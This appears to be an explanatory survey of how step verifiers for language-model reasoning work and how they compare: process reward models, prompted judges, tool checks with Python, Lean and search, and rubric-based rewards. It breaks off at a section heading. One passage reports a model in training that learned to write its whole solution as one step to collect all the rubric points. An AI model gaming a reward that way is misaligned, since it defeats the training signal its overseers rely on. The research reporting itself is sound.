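# Combining weak verifiers of reasoning steps: tools, rubrics and repeated sampling compared with a single judge

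## What is a step verifier, and how reliable is one on its own?

Large language models solve multi-step problems by writing out their reasoning, usually as a chain of short paragraphs that ends in an answer or the last line of a proof. A step verifier judges whether each step in the chain is sound. Most step verifiers are themselves language models, and no general-purpose one is fully reliable. Researchers therefore try to get a better verdict by combining several imperfect signals, such as the result of running code on a calculation, a judgment guided by a written rubric, or repeated judgments from the same verifier. How much this helps depends on how accurate a single verifier is and which mistakes it makes.

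Here is a short solution to the question whether f(40) is prime, where f(n) = n² + n + 41:

1. f(10) = 151.
2. f(n) is prime for n = 0 to 30, so it is prime for every n.
3. So f(40) is prime.

Step 1 is correct. Step 2 is invalid because it generalises from 31 cases to infinitely many. The step is tempting because all 31 values are prime. Step 3 is false, since f(40) = 1681 = 41².

A step is one separately checkable piece of a chain of reasoning, such as a calculation or an inference. In practice, most researchers use a cruder rule and split the text at blank lines, but models differ in how often they leave one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found the resulting steps so uneven that they had a language model redo the breaks. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, split only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence, so that a block of code or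 a long derivation is more likely to stay whole.

Step 3 is hard to label because it follows correctly from step 2, but step 2 is wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by asking a verifier only for the earliest faulty step, which here is step 2. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step that derives from a mistake as wrong, so the right output under its rule is correct, wrong, wrong.

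### Scores, written analyses and prompted judges

A verifier is anything that takes a step, a proof or an answer and returns a verdict or score on its correctness. A weak verifier does better than chance but makes frequent errors.

A process reward model, or PRM, is a model trained to score each step of a solution. The simplest kind outputs only a number. Zheng and colleagues made one from a maths model with 7 billion parameters by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs correct or incorrect, and computing the training loss at the end of each step. Turning a score into a verdict requires choosing a threshold. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) sets the threshold for several PRMs at whichever value gives the best result on one part of the test set, which probably inflates their results slightly. To get a single score for the whole solution, researchers multiply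 the step scores or take the lowest.

The hard part of training a step verifier is getting labels. People marked the steps by hand for PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023. Math-Shepherd later automated the labelling. A language model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the share of finishes that reach the known right answer decides the step's label. This measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, not whether it is sound. If the question had been about f(39), which is 1601 and prime, nearly every continuation from step 2 would end in the right answer, so the invalid generalisation would get a high label.

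On ProcessBench, the Math-Shepherd PRM scored 31.5 out of 100 and the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The two started from different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares PRMs under a shared set-up, and the one trained on automatic pseudo-labels also did very badly at finding errors. Researchers are still looking for cheap labels. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive labels from how much probability the internal router of the model that writes the solution puts on the sub-networks it selects. Other researchers pool the verdicts of existing verifiers, as in the dataset that Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*.

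A generative PRM writes an analysis before it gives its verdict. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives its model the question, the earlier steps with the model's own verdicts on them, the step being judged and all later steps. The model checks whether the step agrees with the earlier ones, whether it is valid in itself, whether later steps make sensible use of it and whether it still serves the question, then labels it correct or incorrect. The later steps help because a solution sometimes takes a detour that looks like an error but turns out to be needed. Including them cut the share of cases in which the model flagged the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

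An LLM judge is a general language model with no special training in checking steps. A researcher gives it the problem and the numbered steps, and asks which steps are wrong. This is the easiest verifier to set up, and it improves whenever general models do. Zhou and colleagues note that the Qwen team's maths PRMs took 860,000 training examples, and that newer general models, some of them much smaller, already outperform those PRMs. A PRM or an LLM judge used alone is a single learned judge, the baseline that any combination has to beat.

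### What the verdicts are for, and why the final answer is not enough

The simplest use of a step verifier is to pick the highest-scoring solution from, say, 64 samples. Developers also use verdicts to remove flawed solutions from training data, and as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model gets credit for sound steps as well as for the right answer. A verdict that identifies a particular step can also serve as feedback to the model. It also shows a human reviewer where to look, which is why Zheng and colleagues present error-finding as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to check.

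Where a reference answer exists, comparing final answers takes much less work than checking steps. It would catch the f(40) solution but pass the f(39) version, which has the same broken step 2, because f(39) is prime. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues' annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (the GSM8K set), 18.8% on the harder MATH set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Those solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models of 2024, so the exact shares are dated, but the problem seems to persist. Wang and colleagues had a panel of models read solutions by the newer nemotron-3-super to problems from the 2026 AIME, a US maths contest. Even where the answer was right, the panel flagged about one defect per solution (0.17 of them fatal). No human checked these judgements.

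For a proof there is usually no final answer to compare at all.

### Two error rates, and two ways of naming them

A verifier errs when it accepts a faulty item, such as step 2 of the example, or rejects a sound one, such as step 1. The first error is called a false acceptance and the second a false alarm. A verifier's detection rate is the share of faulty items that it rejects, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it rejects.

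Papers differ on which class they call positive, so a term like "false positive" can have opposite meanings in two papers. Pandit and colleagues treat "correct" as positive, as do Zhou and colleagues. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) treats "contains an error" as positive.

| | "Correct" is positive | "Contains an error" is positive |
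|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | true negative rate | recall, or true positive rate |
| False alarm rate | 1 minus the true positive rate | false positive rate |
| A false acceptance | a false positive | a false negative |

Plain accuracy is a poor guide when most steps are sound. In the test set of *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols in biology, a verifier that answers "correct" every time is right on 88.53% of steps and never finds an error. Most of the literature on maths therefore reports balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate D and the acceptance rate on sound items S:

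balanced F1 = 2DS / (D + S)

A verifier that passes everything has D = 0 and scores zero. On ProcessBench, the verifier must also name the exact first faulty step in a faulty solution, and rejecting the solution for some other step counts as a miss. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored much lower at naming the first error (69.7) than at telling sound solutions from faulty ones (89.5).

### What a false acceptance costs on hard problems

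Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and only 5% of wrong ones. That sounds good. Now give it 1,000 solutions of which 100 are correct. It accepts 90 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so 33% of what it accepts is wrong. On a harder problem perhaps 10 of the 1,000 are correct. Then it accepts 9 correct solutions and about 50 wrong ones, and 85% of what it accepts is wrong. In general, if a share p of all solutions is correct and the verifier accepts a share S of correct solutions and a share A of wrong ones, the wrong share among the accepted is

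(1 − p)A / [(1 − p)A + pS]

When p is small, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong depends almost entirely on A. In the 1% case, accepting every correct solution instead of 90% of them lowers that share from 85% to 83%. Cutting false acceptances from 5% to 0.5% instead lowers it to 35%. A false alarm discards a good solution, but one can often sample another.

The detection rate also tends to drop on exactly these problems. Zhang and colleagues list results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from late 2024, as a prompted judge on ProcessBench. It located the error in 72.5% of faulty grade-school solutions but only 28.2% of faulty Omni-MATH ones, while its acceptance of sound solutions fell much less, from 96.9% to 90.5%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same decline on harder sets for its own prompted judge. Pandit and colleagues found that, from their strongest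 judge to their weakest, detection fell towards zero while acceptance of sound steps rose towards 100%, because the weak judges were passing nearly every step. Detection also varied with which model wrote the solution. In Pandit and colleagues' self-checking experiment, every judge found it easiest to catch the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote the solutions.

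### Scores on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

ProcessBench has 3,400 cases, 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 from each of the three harder sets. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the first faulty step. Three experts labelled each case, and a fourth and a fifth were added if they disagreed. The team dropped about 30% of solutions because no three of the five experts gave the same answer, so the benchmark probably favours errors that experts agree on.

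In the original tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, GPT-4o 61.9, and the best PRM 56.5. PRMs have since improved, with Zhang and colleagues reporting 75.8 in November 2026 for the 14-billion-parameter version of their generative PRM. The strongest judge in their comparison is still o1-mini, which is twelve points ahead, and they include no frontier model from 2026. So 87.9 is best read as a minimum for what a single judge can score on this benchmark.

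Hard2Verify is a harder test than ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them, and kept 200 solutions. Annotators spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. They marked 780 as wrong, including any that were true but insufficiently justified. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 and 2.5.

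GPT-5 was the best judge at labelling every step in October 2025, with a balanced F1 of 85.8. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with the same prompt and got 85.3. When they used their own longer prompt to also ask for the severity of each defect and the evidence for it, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (73.7), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71.2), Gemini 3.1 Pro (69.5) and the open model GLM-5.2 (69.4). Opus 4.6 was right 82% of the time when it flagged a step, but it missed more than a third of the faulty steps.

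The scores in that ranking depend on the prompt and the reasoning effort as well as the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 83.1 with the original prompt. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6 with the original prompt and at most 69.3 in three runs with the longer one. Among these judges, Wang and colleagues report a score with the original prompt only for GPT-5.4, so some of its ten-point lead may come from how well it handles their longer prompt. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 61.5 to 74.6.

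### Whole proofs, and the limits of the labels

Proofs in university mathematics are harder still to verify. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, with expert verdicts, and tested single judges on them. They also checked whether a judge that rejected a flawed proof had found the same flaw as the experts.

| Judge | Detection rate | Detected, with a sound rationale | False alarm rate |
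|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an explanation that the experts' analysis did not support. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever rejected a valid proof, but it accepted most of the flawed ones. At GPT-5.5's error rates, if one proof in ten were valid, three quarters of the accepted proofs would be wrong. That figure somewhat overstates the problem for everyday use, because Kong and colleagues deliberately selected proofs on which a smaller verifier kept changing its verdict. But research mathematics looks no easier. Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, and a single pass found 54% of the errors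 that mathematicians had reported when refereeing those proofs.

All these numbers are measured against human labels, which become less reliable as the mathematics gets harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade 48 solutions to US olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. Graders also miss errors. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten proofs from IMO-GradingBench that were labelled "correct" but that Gemini 3 Pro had rejected, and found a critical error in eight. So some of the rejections counted as a strong judge's false alarms are correct. This could partly explain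 why GPT-5.4 does no better than GPT-5 on Hard2Verify, though the review did not cover that benchmark.

### How a judge lets an error through

Pandit and colleagues read verdicts by Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, and repeatedly found that it accepted claims that were only partly argued. In one solution to a problem from the 2023 olympiad shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human annotators caught this, but Seed-OSS-36B passed the step and did not mention the generalisation. This is the same mistake as in the f(n) example, but in harder mathematics.

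Zhou and colleagues saw a similar thing in simple arithmetic. A solution to a problem about bandages had simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. Qwen3-8B, acting as the judge, reviewed the line without redoing the calculation and called it correct. Across such cases, the written check mostly justified a verdict the model seemed to have already reached. To test this, they added a fixed vector, pointing from "wrongly accepts" towards "rightly rejects", to the model's internal state just before it wrote its check of a step. Adding the vector everywhere made the judge catch more errors but also reject more sound solutions. On the bandages line, it made the model do the calculation and get the correct answer, x + 59.

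## What can a tool call settle about a step?

Qwen3-8B passed the bandages line because it never did the arithmetic. A computer algebra system always does the arithmetic, so a verifier that compared its result with the line would have found the error. Larger models make the same mistake. *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks steps with an external tool. In one example on its project page, a solution adds up nine quiz scores and gets 570, which omits the last score; the correct sum is 630. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, passed the step, but the tool caught the error.

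A reasoning step is written in prose, which tools can't check directly. The verifier has to pick out a checkable claim, translate it into code, a query or a formal statement, run the tool, and use the output to judge the step. A language model usually does all of this except run the tool.

### How an error gets in

A tool call can easily settle step 3 of the f(n) example, "So f(40) is prime", because it concerns a single fact about a single number. Two lines of Python find the factor 41, which shows that the step is wrong without relying on a judge's opinion.

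Step 2 is the claim that f(n) is prime for n = 0 to 30, so it is prime for every n. If a model runs a loop over those 31 values, it gets "true" every time, and if it treats that as a pass, it accepts a faulty step. The output is correct, but it tests only the premise of the step, not the inference. A longer loop could refute the conclusion by finding a counterexample, but no number of successful cases can prove a claim about every n. Here the loop would have to reach n = 40, because f(n) is prime for every n from 0 to 39.

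A model can pick the right claim to check and still translate it wrongly. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn each step into a theorem in Lean 4, a formal language in which a small trusted program checks every inference of a proof. Lean guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but GPT-4o writes the assumptions, and Lean doesn't check them against the original problem. In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 at 60% off, and the step gives the original price as $36. GPT-4o wrote the assumption "sale price = 0.4 × original price", and Lean accepted a proof of $36. If GPT-4o had misread "60% off" as "60% of" and written 0.6, Lean would have accepted a proof of $24 instead, and the correct step would have had no proof.

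For step 3, this choice determines whether the theorem can be proved. If the translator lists step 2 among the assumptions, the theorem is "if f(n) is prime for every n, then f(40) is prime", which has a one-line proof. If the translator leaves step 2 out, the theorem is false. Both translations are reasonable, and they correspond to the two ways of labelling step 3 that ProcessBench and Hard2Verify use. The first has a further problem because step 2 is false, and a false assumption makes every statement provable, including f(40) = 7.

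Running the program is the most reliable part of a tool call, but it isn't perfect. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3 because of rounding. Many computer algebra systems simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1 without warning that the original expression is undefined at x = 1. More often, the program crashes or runs out of time and returns nothing useful.

This makes the last stage, interpreting the result, difficult. A crash is no evidence about whether the step is correct, and a failed proof is only weak evidence that it is wrong. In *Safe*, a separate model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gets up to 16 attempts to prove each theorem. If all of them fail, the step may be false, GPT-4o may have written a bad theorem, or the prover may not have been good enough. Liu and colleagues found that 56.7% of the steps with a proof came from solutions that reached the right answer, against 40.4% of the steps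 whose proof failed. Refuting a step requires proving its negation, which for step 2 means proving that f(40) is composite.

### What a pass means for each kind of tool

| Tool | What it can check | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Calculations, finite lists of cases, the state of a program | The claim holds for the inputs that ran | All other inputs |
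| Computer algebra | Identities, equations, derivatives, integrals | Two expressions agree under the declared assumptions | Excluded values, wrong assumptions |
| Search | Facts, citations, guidelines | Some source supports the claim | Whether the source is right, and whether the step follows from it |
| Proof checker | Anything that someone can state formally and prove | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what the step means |

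Proof checkers can settle more mathematical steps than other tools can. Liu and colleagues formalised a step in which a certain sum of absolute values is zero if and only if x + 4 = 0. The claim covers every real number, in both directions, so checking examples in a loop could not establish it, but Lean accepted a proof of it.

Outside mathematics, the useful tool is often search. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues) retrieves passages from medical knowledge bases and checks each step of a clinical argument against them. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that a step based on a retrieved passage needs both valid logic and support in the passage, so the verifier has to check both. A step can, for example, cite a real guideline correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

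Search results also need checking. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell real scientific papers from fabricated ones among search results. Llama-3.2-11B caught 5% of the fabricated papers. GPT-5-Mini caught 87% but accepted only 18% of the real ones, which makes it nearly useless as a filter. The team's own 8-billion-parameter model did best, catching 88% of the fabricated papers and accepting 54% of the real ones.

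### How many steps a tool can reach

Even a tool that is always right helps little if it can't check most steps. *Safe* gives the best count of the steps a tool can check in ordinary written mathematics. Liu and colleagues took 500 problems from the MATH training set, had Llama 3.1 solve them repeatedly, and ran the resulting 43,652 steps through their pipeline.

- GPT-4o produced a valid Lean statement for 30,809 steps, or 70.6% (the paper prints 72.2%). The remainder combines failed translations with steps that GPT-4o considered too simple to need a check.
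- The prover found a proof for 25,017 of those statements, which is 57% of all steps.
- GPT-4o-mini, asked whether each statement matched its step, rated 18.6% of the statements as poor matches.

If poor matches are as common among the proved statements as among the others, fewer than half of all steps ended up with a proof of the step's own claim. These were fairly easy competition problems, and the models date from 2024. Current provers are far stronger, so the share of provable statements would surely be higher today. It's less clear how much translation, where the pipeline lost the most steps, has improved. Coverage also varied by subject. Only 873 of the statements were about geometry, which is awkward to express in Lean, and the prover proved 72% of those, compared with 82% in number theory.

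The way a solution is written also affects how well it can be translated for a formal check. *StepProof* (Hu and Grechuk, 2025) breaks a written proof into small formal subproofs so that it can be checked sentence by sentence. Hu and Grechuk found that the translation into formal subproofs improved when they made small manual edits so that each sentence could be checked separately. A developer who controls the model that writes the solutions could ask it to write this way from the start.

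*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) avoids translation by using logic problems and proofs that are already in a formal language. It labels each step with Z3, an automatic logic solver, or Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, and uses the labels to train a PRM. This keeps translation errors out of the labels, but the PRM must still apply what it learned to solutions in ordinary prose.

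Programs are the other natural case for tool checks. *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict what a given program will do. GPT-4o adds print statements to the program at important points, such as after an assignment or just before a function returns. The solving model then predicts each printed value in turn, and the Python interpreter supplies the true values. Each step is a claim like "last_dependency is now Xsdlqjcj", and checking it means comparing two strings.

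Wang and colleagues also tried prompted models as judges of these intermediate states. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B judged 64.8% of them correctly and GPT-4o 72.6%. The interpreter scores 100% because its output defines the right answer. Both judges are old, and a frontier model of late 2026 would probably do much better, but it could at best match the interpreter, and each check would cost much more.

The same experiments show again that a model can give a correct final answer after getting intermediate steps wrong. CodeReasoner-7B, an earlier model for this task, got 85.6% of the final outputs right but only 63.5% of the intermediate values. In one worked case, a model misapplies Python's capitalisation rules and carries the mistake through three printed values, but still gives the correct final string.

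Even here the tool checks only part of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues allow no print statements inside loops, because the output would get too long, and they drop programs that print more than ten lines. The tool does not check the prose that the model writes between the predicted values. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the program by recording every statement that the interpreter executes, including those inside loops. It uses this record to generate questions with a single right answer, such as which statement runs next or what type a variable now has, but puts at most ten questions to the model for each program. Neither method can check whether the program was a sensible one to write.

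### Accuracy with and without the tool

The cleanest comparison comes from *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a generative PRM to check steps by writing code. For each step, the model writes an analysis, then a short Python program to test the step. The system runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there to a verdict. The step's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". The training set had only 23,000 examples, which a larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote in the same format.

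The team then removed the parts one at a time. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four sets of ProcessBench, with eight verdicts per step averaged into one.

| Trained on | Basis of the verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | Code, not run | 64.2 |
| Code only | Code, run | 69.6 |
| Analysis only | Analysis | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis | 79.3 |
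| Analysis and code | Analysis and code, not run | 79.9 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis and code, run | 80.5 |

Running the code raises the score by 5.4 points when the verifier has only code. When the verifier also has a written analysis, running the code adds 0.6 points, some of which may be due to chance. On grade-school problems, adding the code raised the score from 78.8 to 81.0, but the score was the same whether or not the code ran. On OlympiadBench, the full system scored 78.4, slightly less than the analysis alone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the written reasoning.

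The gain may be small because a model that works through a step carefully already catches most of the slips a program would catch, or because the remaining errors are like the one in step 2, where the calculation is right but the inference is wrong. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. The tool did not turn a small model into a top verifier. Even the 32-billion-parameter GenPRM, with code and eight votes, scored 82.6, while o1-mini scored 87.9 without code.

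Sci-PRM looks like a much stronger case for tools. Its setting is different, because here the solutions themselves contain tool calls. A model answering a chemistry or biology question might run a program that computes a property of a molecule, and the verifier has to judge whether this was the right tool, with the right inputs, and whether the solution then used the output properly. General models find this hard. GPT-5-Mini had an F1 score of 0.83 on steps without a tool call and 0.53 on steps with one. (This is ordinary F1, so the figures are not comparable with the balanced F1 scores on ProcessBench.)

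To get training labels, Zhao and colleagues first ran every tool call. They labelled a step wrong if its program crashed or took longer than 300 seconds, or if its search returned nothing. In a second stage, a model finished the solution several times from each remaining step, while an LLM judge criticised the model's choice and use of tools. They labelled the step correct if enough of these attempts reached the known answer. This stage resembles the Math-Shepherd method and, like it, can pass unsound steps that lead to the right answer.

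On one set of steps with tool calls, about molecules and proteins, the base model judged 51% correctly without running any code. When it could run the code, its accuracy rose to 86% according to the paper's table, or 81% according to its text. This is by far the largest gain from a tool in this literature, but part of it comes from how the steps were labelled. The first labelling stage marks a step as wrong if its code fails to run, so a verifier that runs the code can directly observe one of the criteria behind the labels. With code execution, the average check took 283 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for outside services such as a protein database.

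Sci-PRM itself is meant to avoid that wait. It is a PRM trained on these labels to predict the verdict without running anything, and it got 76% right in 0.76 seconds. Across all the steps with tool calls, its F1 was 0.562, barely ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 0.559. So a model can learn to guess much of what the tool would show, at least on the kind of problem it was trained on.

GroundedPRM similarly uses a tool to make training labels. It turns each step into a query to a tool such as Wolfram Alpha, combines the result with whether the solution reached the right answer, and trains a PRM on the resulting labels. That PRM scored 39.7 on ProcessBench, against 31.5 for the Math-Shepherd PRM, with about a tenth of the training data. The tool checks probably explain part of the improvement, but the two training methods also differ in other ways. The score is still far below the 56.5 of the PRM that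 Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels.

Lean's benefit was measured on whole answers. Liu and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem and picked one using the Math-Shepherd PRM, the Lean results, or both. A very small neural network converts the sequence of Lean outcomes (proved, not proved, not translated, no check needed) into a single score, so one failed proof doesn't automatically rule out a solution. On MATH-500, with solutions by Llama 3.1, selecting with the PRM alone gave a correct answer 58.1% of the time, with the Lean score alone 55.1%, and with both 60.0%.

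They also ran a control that many papers omit, replacing Lean with a second learned reward model. The best such pair reached 59.6%, so using formal proofs instead added about two correct answers per 500 problems. With solutions by DeepSeek-Math the difference was larger, 52.4% against 50.1%. These gains seem small for a method that needs four to eight times as many model calls per step as a PRM. Each new statement also needs its own translation, and *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) notes that the work such methods require therefore grows in proportion to the number of statements.

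### Is a tool independent of the judge?

The usual argument for tools is that they fail for different reasons than language models do. This is true of the Python interpreter, which isn't trained on data and whose output doesn't depend on how confidently a step is worded. But if a language model writes the code or interprets the result, the check as a whole can still fail for the same reasons as the judge.

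In GenPRM, one model writes the analysis, then code based on that analysis, and finally the verdict. If the analysis takes "60% off" to mean "60% of", the code will most likely test the same misreading, run without errors and confirm it. The training examples raise a further concern. When the output of the code contradicted the analysis, QwQ-32B revised its reasoning until the two agreed. That is the right behaviour if the analysis was wrong, but a model can also reach agreement by adjusting the code. Zhao and colleagues discarded about half of the data, wherever the final verdicts disagreed with labels from a separate method, so the worst cases probably dropped out. The 0.6 points in the ablation are only the net effect, so they don't show how often the code overturned a wrong analysis and how often it failed to correct one.

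*Safe* uses more models, with GPT-4o translating the steps and DeepSeek-Prover proving them. This division guards against bad proofs, which Lean would reject anyway, but it doesn't guard against bad translations. GPT-4o-mini estimated that 18.6% of the translations were poor, but it is a smaller model from the same developer as GPT-4o, so it may have misread some steps in the same way and missed those errors.

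Some newer systems therefore check the translation separately. *JURY-RL* (2026), which verifies final answers rather than steps, compares the formal statement with the original text before any proof starts. *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalising research mathematics, is more cautious. A model first reads only the Lean file and describes in plain English what it states, and that description is then compared with the original text. The order matters because a model that has just read the original tends to see its meaning in the Lean code whether or not it is there. For the most important checks, *AIProver* has a fresh agent that has never seen the original write the description.

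This would probably catch a bad translation of step 2. If the Lean statement covered only n ≤ 30, the fresh agent would write "f(n) is prime for n up to 30", which is plainly weaker than "for every n". It would not catch a mistake that the translator and the fresh agent both make. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A model that treats this as ordinary subtraction will write a wrong statement, and a second copy of the same model will translate it back into the intended claim.

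A tool call's result depends least on the model when the model only chooses where to look. In StepCodeReasoner, GPT-4o chooses where to put the print statements, and the interpreter supplies the values. When Wang and colleagues used a much smaller open model instead, it chose the same places in 84% of the programs, and the average score of a model trained on the result fell by 2.3 points. As long as the print statements don't change what the program does, a badly placed one leaves a step unchecked but can't make a false value pass as true.

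## What does a rubric add to a judge's verdict?

A judge can reject step 2 of the f(n) example without running any code, but whether it does depends partly on its instructions. If it is told only to decide whether each step is correct, it may confirm the 31 values and accept the step.

A rubric is a list of criteria on which the judge gives separate verdicts. For example, the criterion "a claim about every n has an argument that covers every n" does not apply to step 1, which concerns only f(10), or to step 3, which concerns only f(40). It applies to step 2, which fails because its argument stops at n = 30. The judge still has to read the step properly, but with this criterion it has to look for an argument that covers n > 30.

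### General rubrics and marking schemes

The criterion about every n belongs to a general rubric, which applies to any problem in a subject. A marking scheme covers a single problem. For the question of whether f(40) is prime, it might give credit for rewriting 40² + 40 + 41 as 41 × 41 and deduct points for generalising from small cases. A marking scheme is more exact than a general rubric, but its author has to know how to solve the problem, and every new problem needs a new scheme.

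People can write either kind of rubric, but a language model usually writes them when a whole training set needs them. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write marking schemes for about 5,000 olympiad-level problems, which they used to train a small model to write proofs. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. It also lists claims that earn nothing, and caps the mark at 5 out of 7 for a proof with a particular gap. Ma and colleagues developed the format for ProofGrader, their system for marking proofs with a language model.

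### How criteria become a verdict

The usual method is a weighted share. If v is 1 for a criterion that the solution meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, and w is the weight of the criterion, then

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use this formula with weights of 5, 3 and 1 for critical, major and minor criteria.

A rubric's total score doesn't show where a solution went wrong. Suppose a rubric has four criteria of equal weight: the calculations are right, general claims have general arguments, each conclusion follows from earlier steps, and the solution answers the question. The f(40) solution fails only the second criterion and scores 0.75, which is fairly high for an argument that proves nothing. A solution with a sound argument and one arithmetic slip fails only the first criterion and also scores 0.75, although its fault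 is of a different kind and in a different step.

Under the stricter any-reject rule, the judge rejects a solution that fails even one criterion. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with long checklists of known errors. The rule prevents a fatal flaw from being averaged out by passes on other criteria, but each added criterion raises the chance of rejecting a sound solution. If a judge applies 20 criteria to a sound solution and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of rejecting it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

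### Tying each criterion to a step

A single score for a solution doesn't show which steps are wrong. This matters most when the score is a training reward, because every step then gets the same credit. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often that credit is wrong by having a language model judge each step of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. It judged 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with the right answer, and 49.9% of the steps correct in solutions with the wrong answer. A single reward for the whole solution encourages those wrong steps and discourages those correct ones.

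Their method gives each step its own reward:

1. GPT-5 solves a problem several times, compares its correct attempts with its flawed ones, and writes a rubric of about eight items. Most are steps that a standard solution needs. The others are common mistakes, called pitfalls, optional bonuses for an especially good approach, and the final answer.
2. The model in training writes eight solutions with numbered steps. For each solution, a judge (gpt-oss-20b) returns two things per rubric item: whether it holds, and the number of the step it concerns.
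3. The method shares out 0.8 points among the expected steps, −1 among the pitfalls and 1 among the bonuses, and adds up the points for each step. With four expected steps and one pitfall in the rubric, a step that does one of the expected things gets 0.2, and a step that falls into the pitfall loses a full point.
4. It compares each step's total d with the totals for the step of the same number in the other solutions, by computing (d − mean) / standard deviation. It adds the result to the ordinary reward for a correct final answer.

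The comparison in the last stage is somewhat crude, because the second step of one solution may not do the same job as the second step of another. Even so, the method did better than its competitors. The table shows the average percentage of correct final answers on six maths benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Final answer only | 67.3 | 72.3 |
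| Rubric, one total per solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric, scored step by step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

The two rubric methods used the same criteria and the same judge, so the difference between them comes from how they assign credit. For the smaller model, assigning credit by step added 3.6 points, about twice the gain from adding the rubric to the final-answer reward. On code generation, assigning credit by step gained much less over the single total, between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

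When Xie and colleagues removed the comparison between solutions, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 56.8%. The model had learned to write its entire solution as one step, which received all the points.

It is less clear whether the method makes the reasoning sounder. On the 2025 AIME, 14 of 30 solutions had a right answer and no faulty step after training with the method, compared with 10 of 29 after training with a single total score. The difference is only four solutions, and a language model judged the steps.

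The judge also has to assign each rubric item's points to the right step. Two authors checked 664 items from 100 solutions. In 89.3% of cases, they agreed with the judge on whether the item held. When they and the judge both named a specific step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. These disagreements seem to do little harm, since replacing the judge with Qwen3-4B, a much weaker model, lowered average accuracy only from 72.5% to 71.0%.

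### Using the judge's uncertainty

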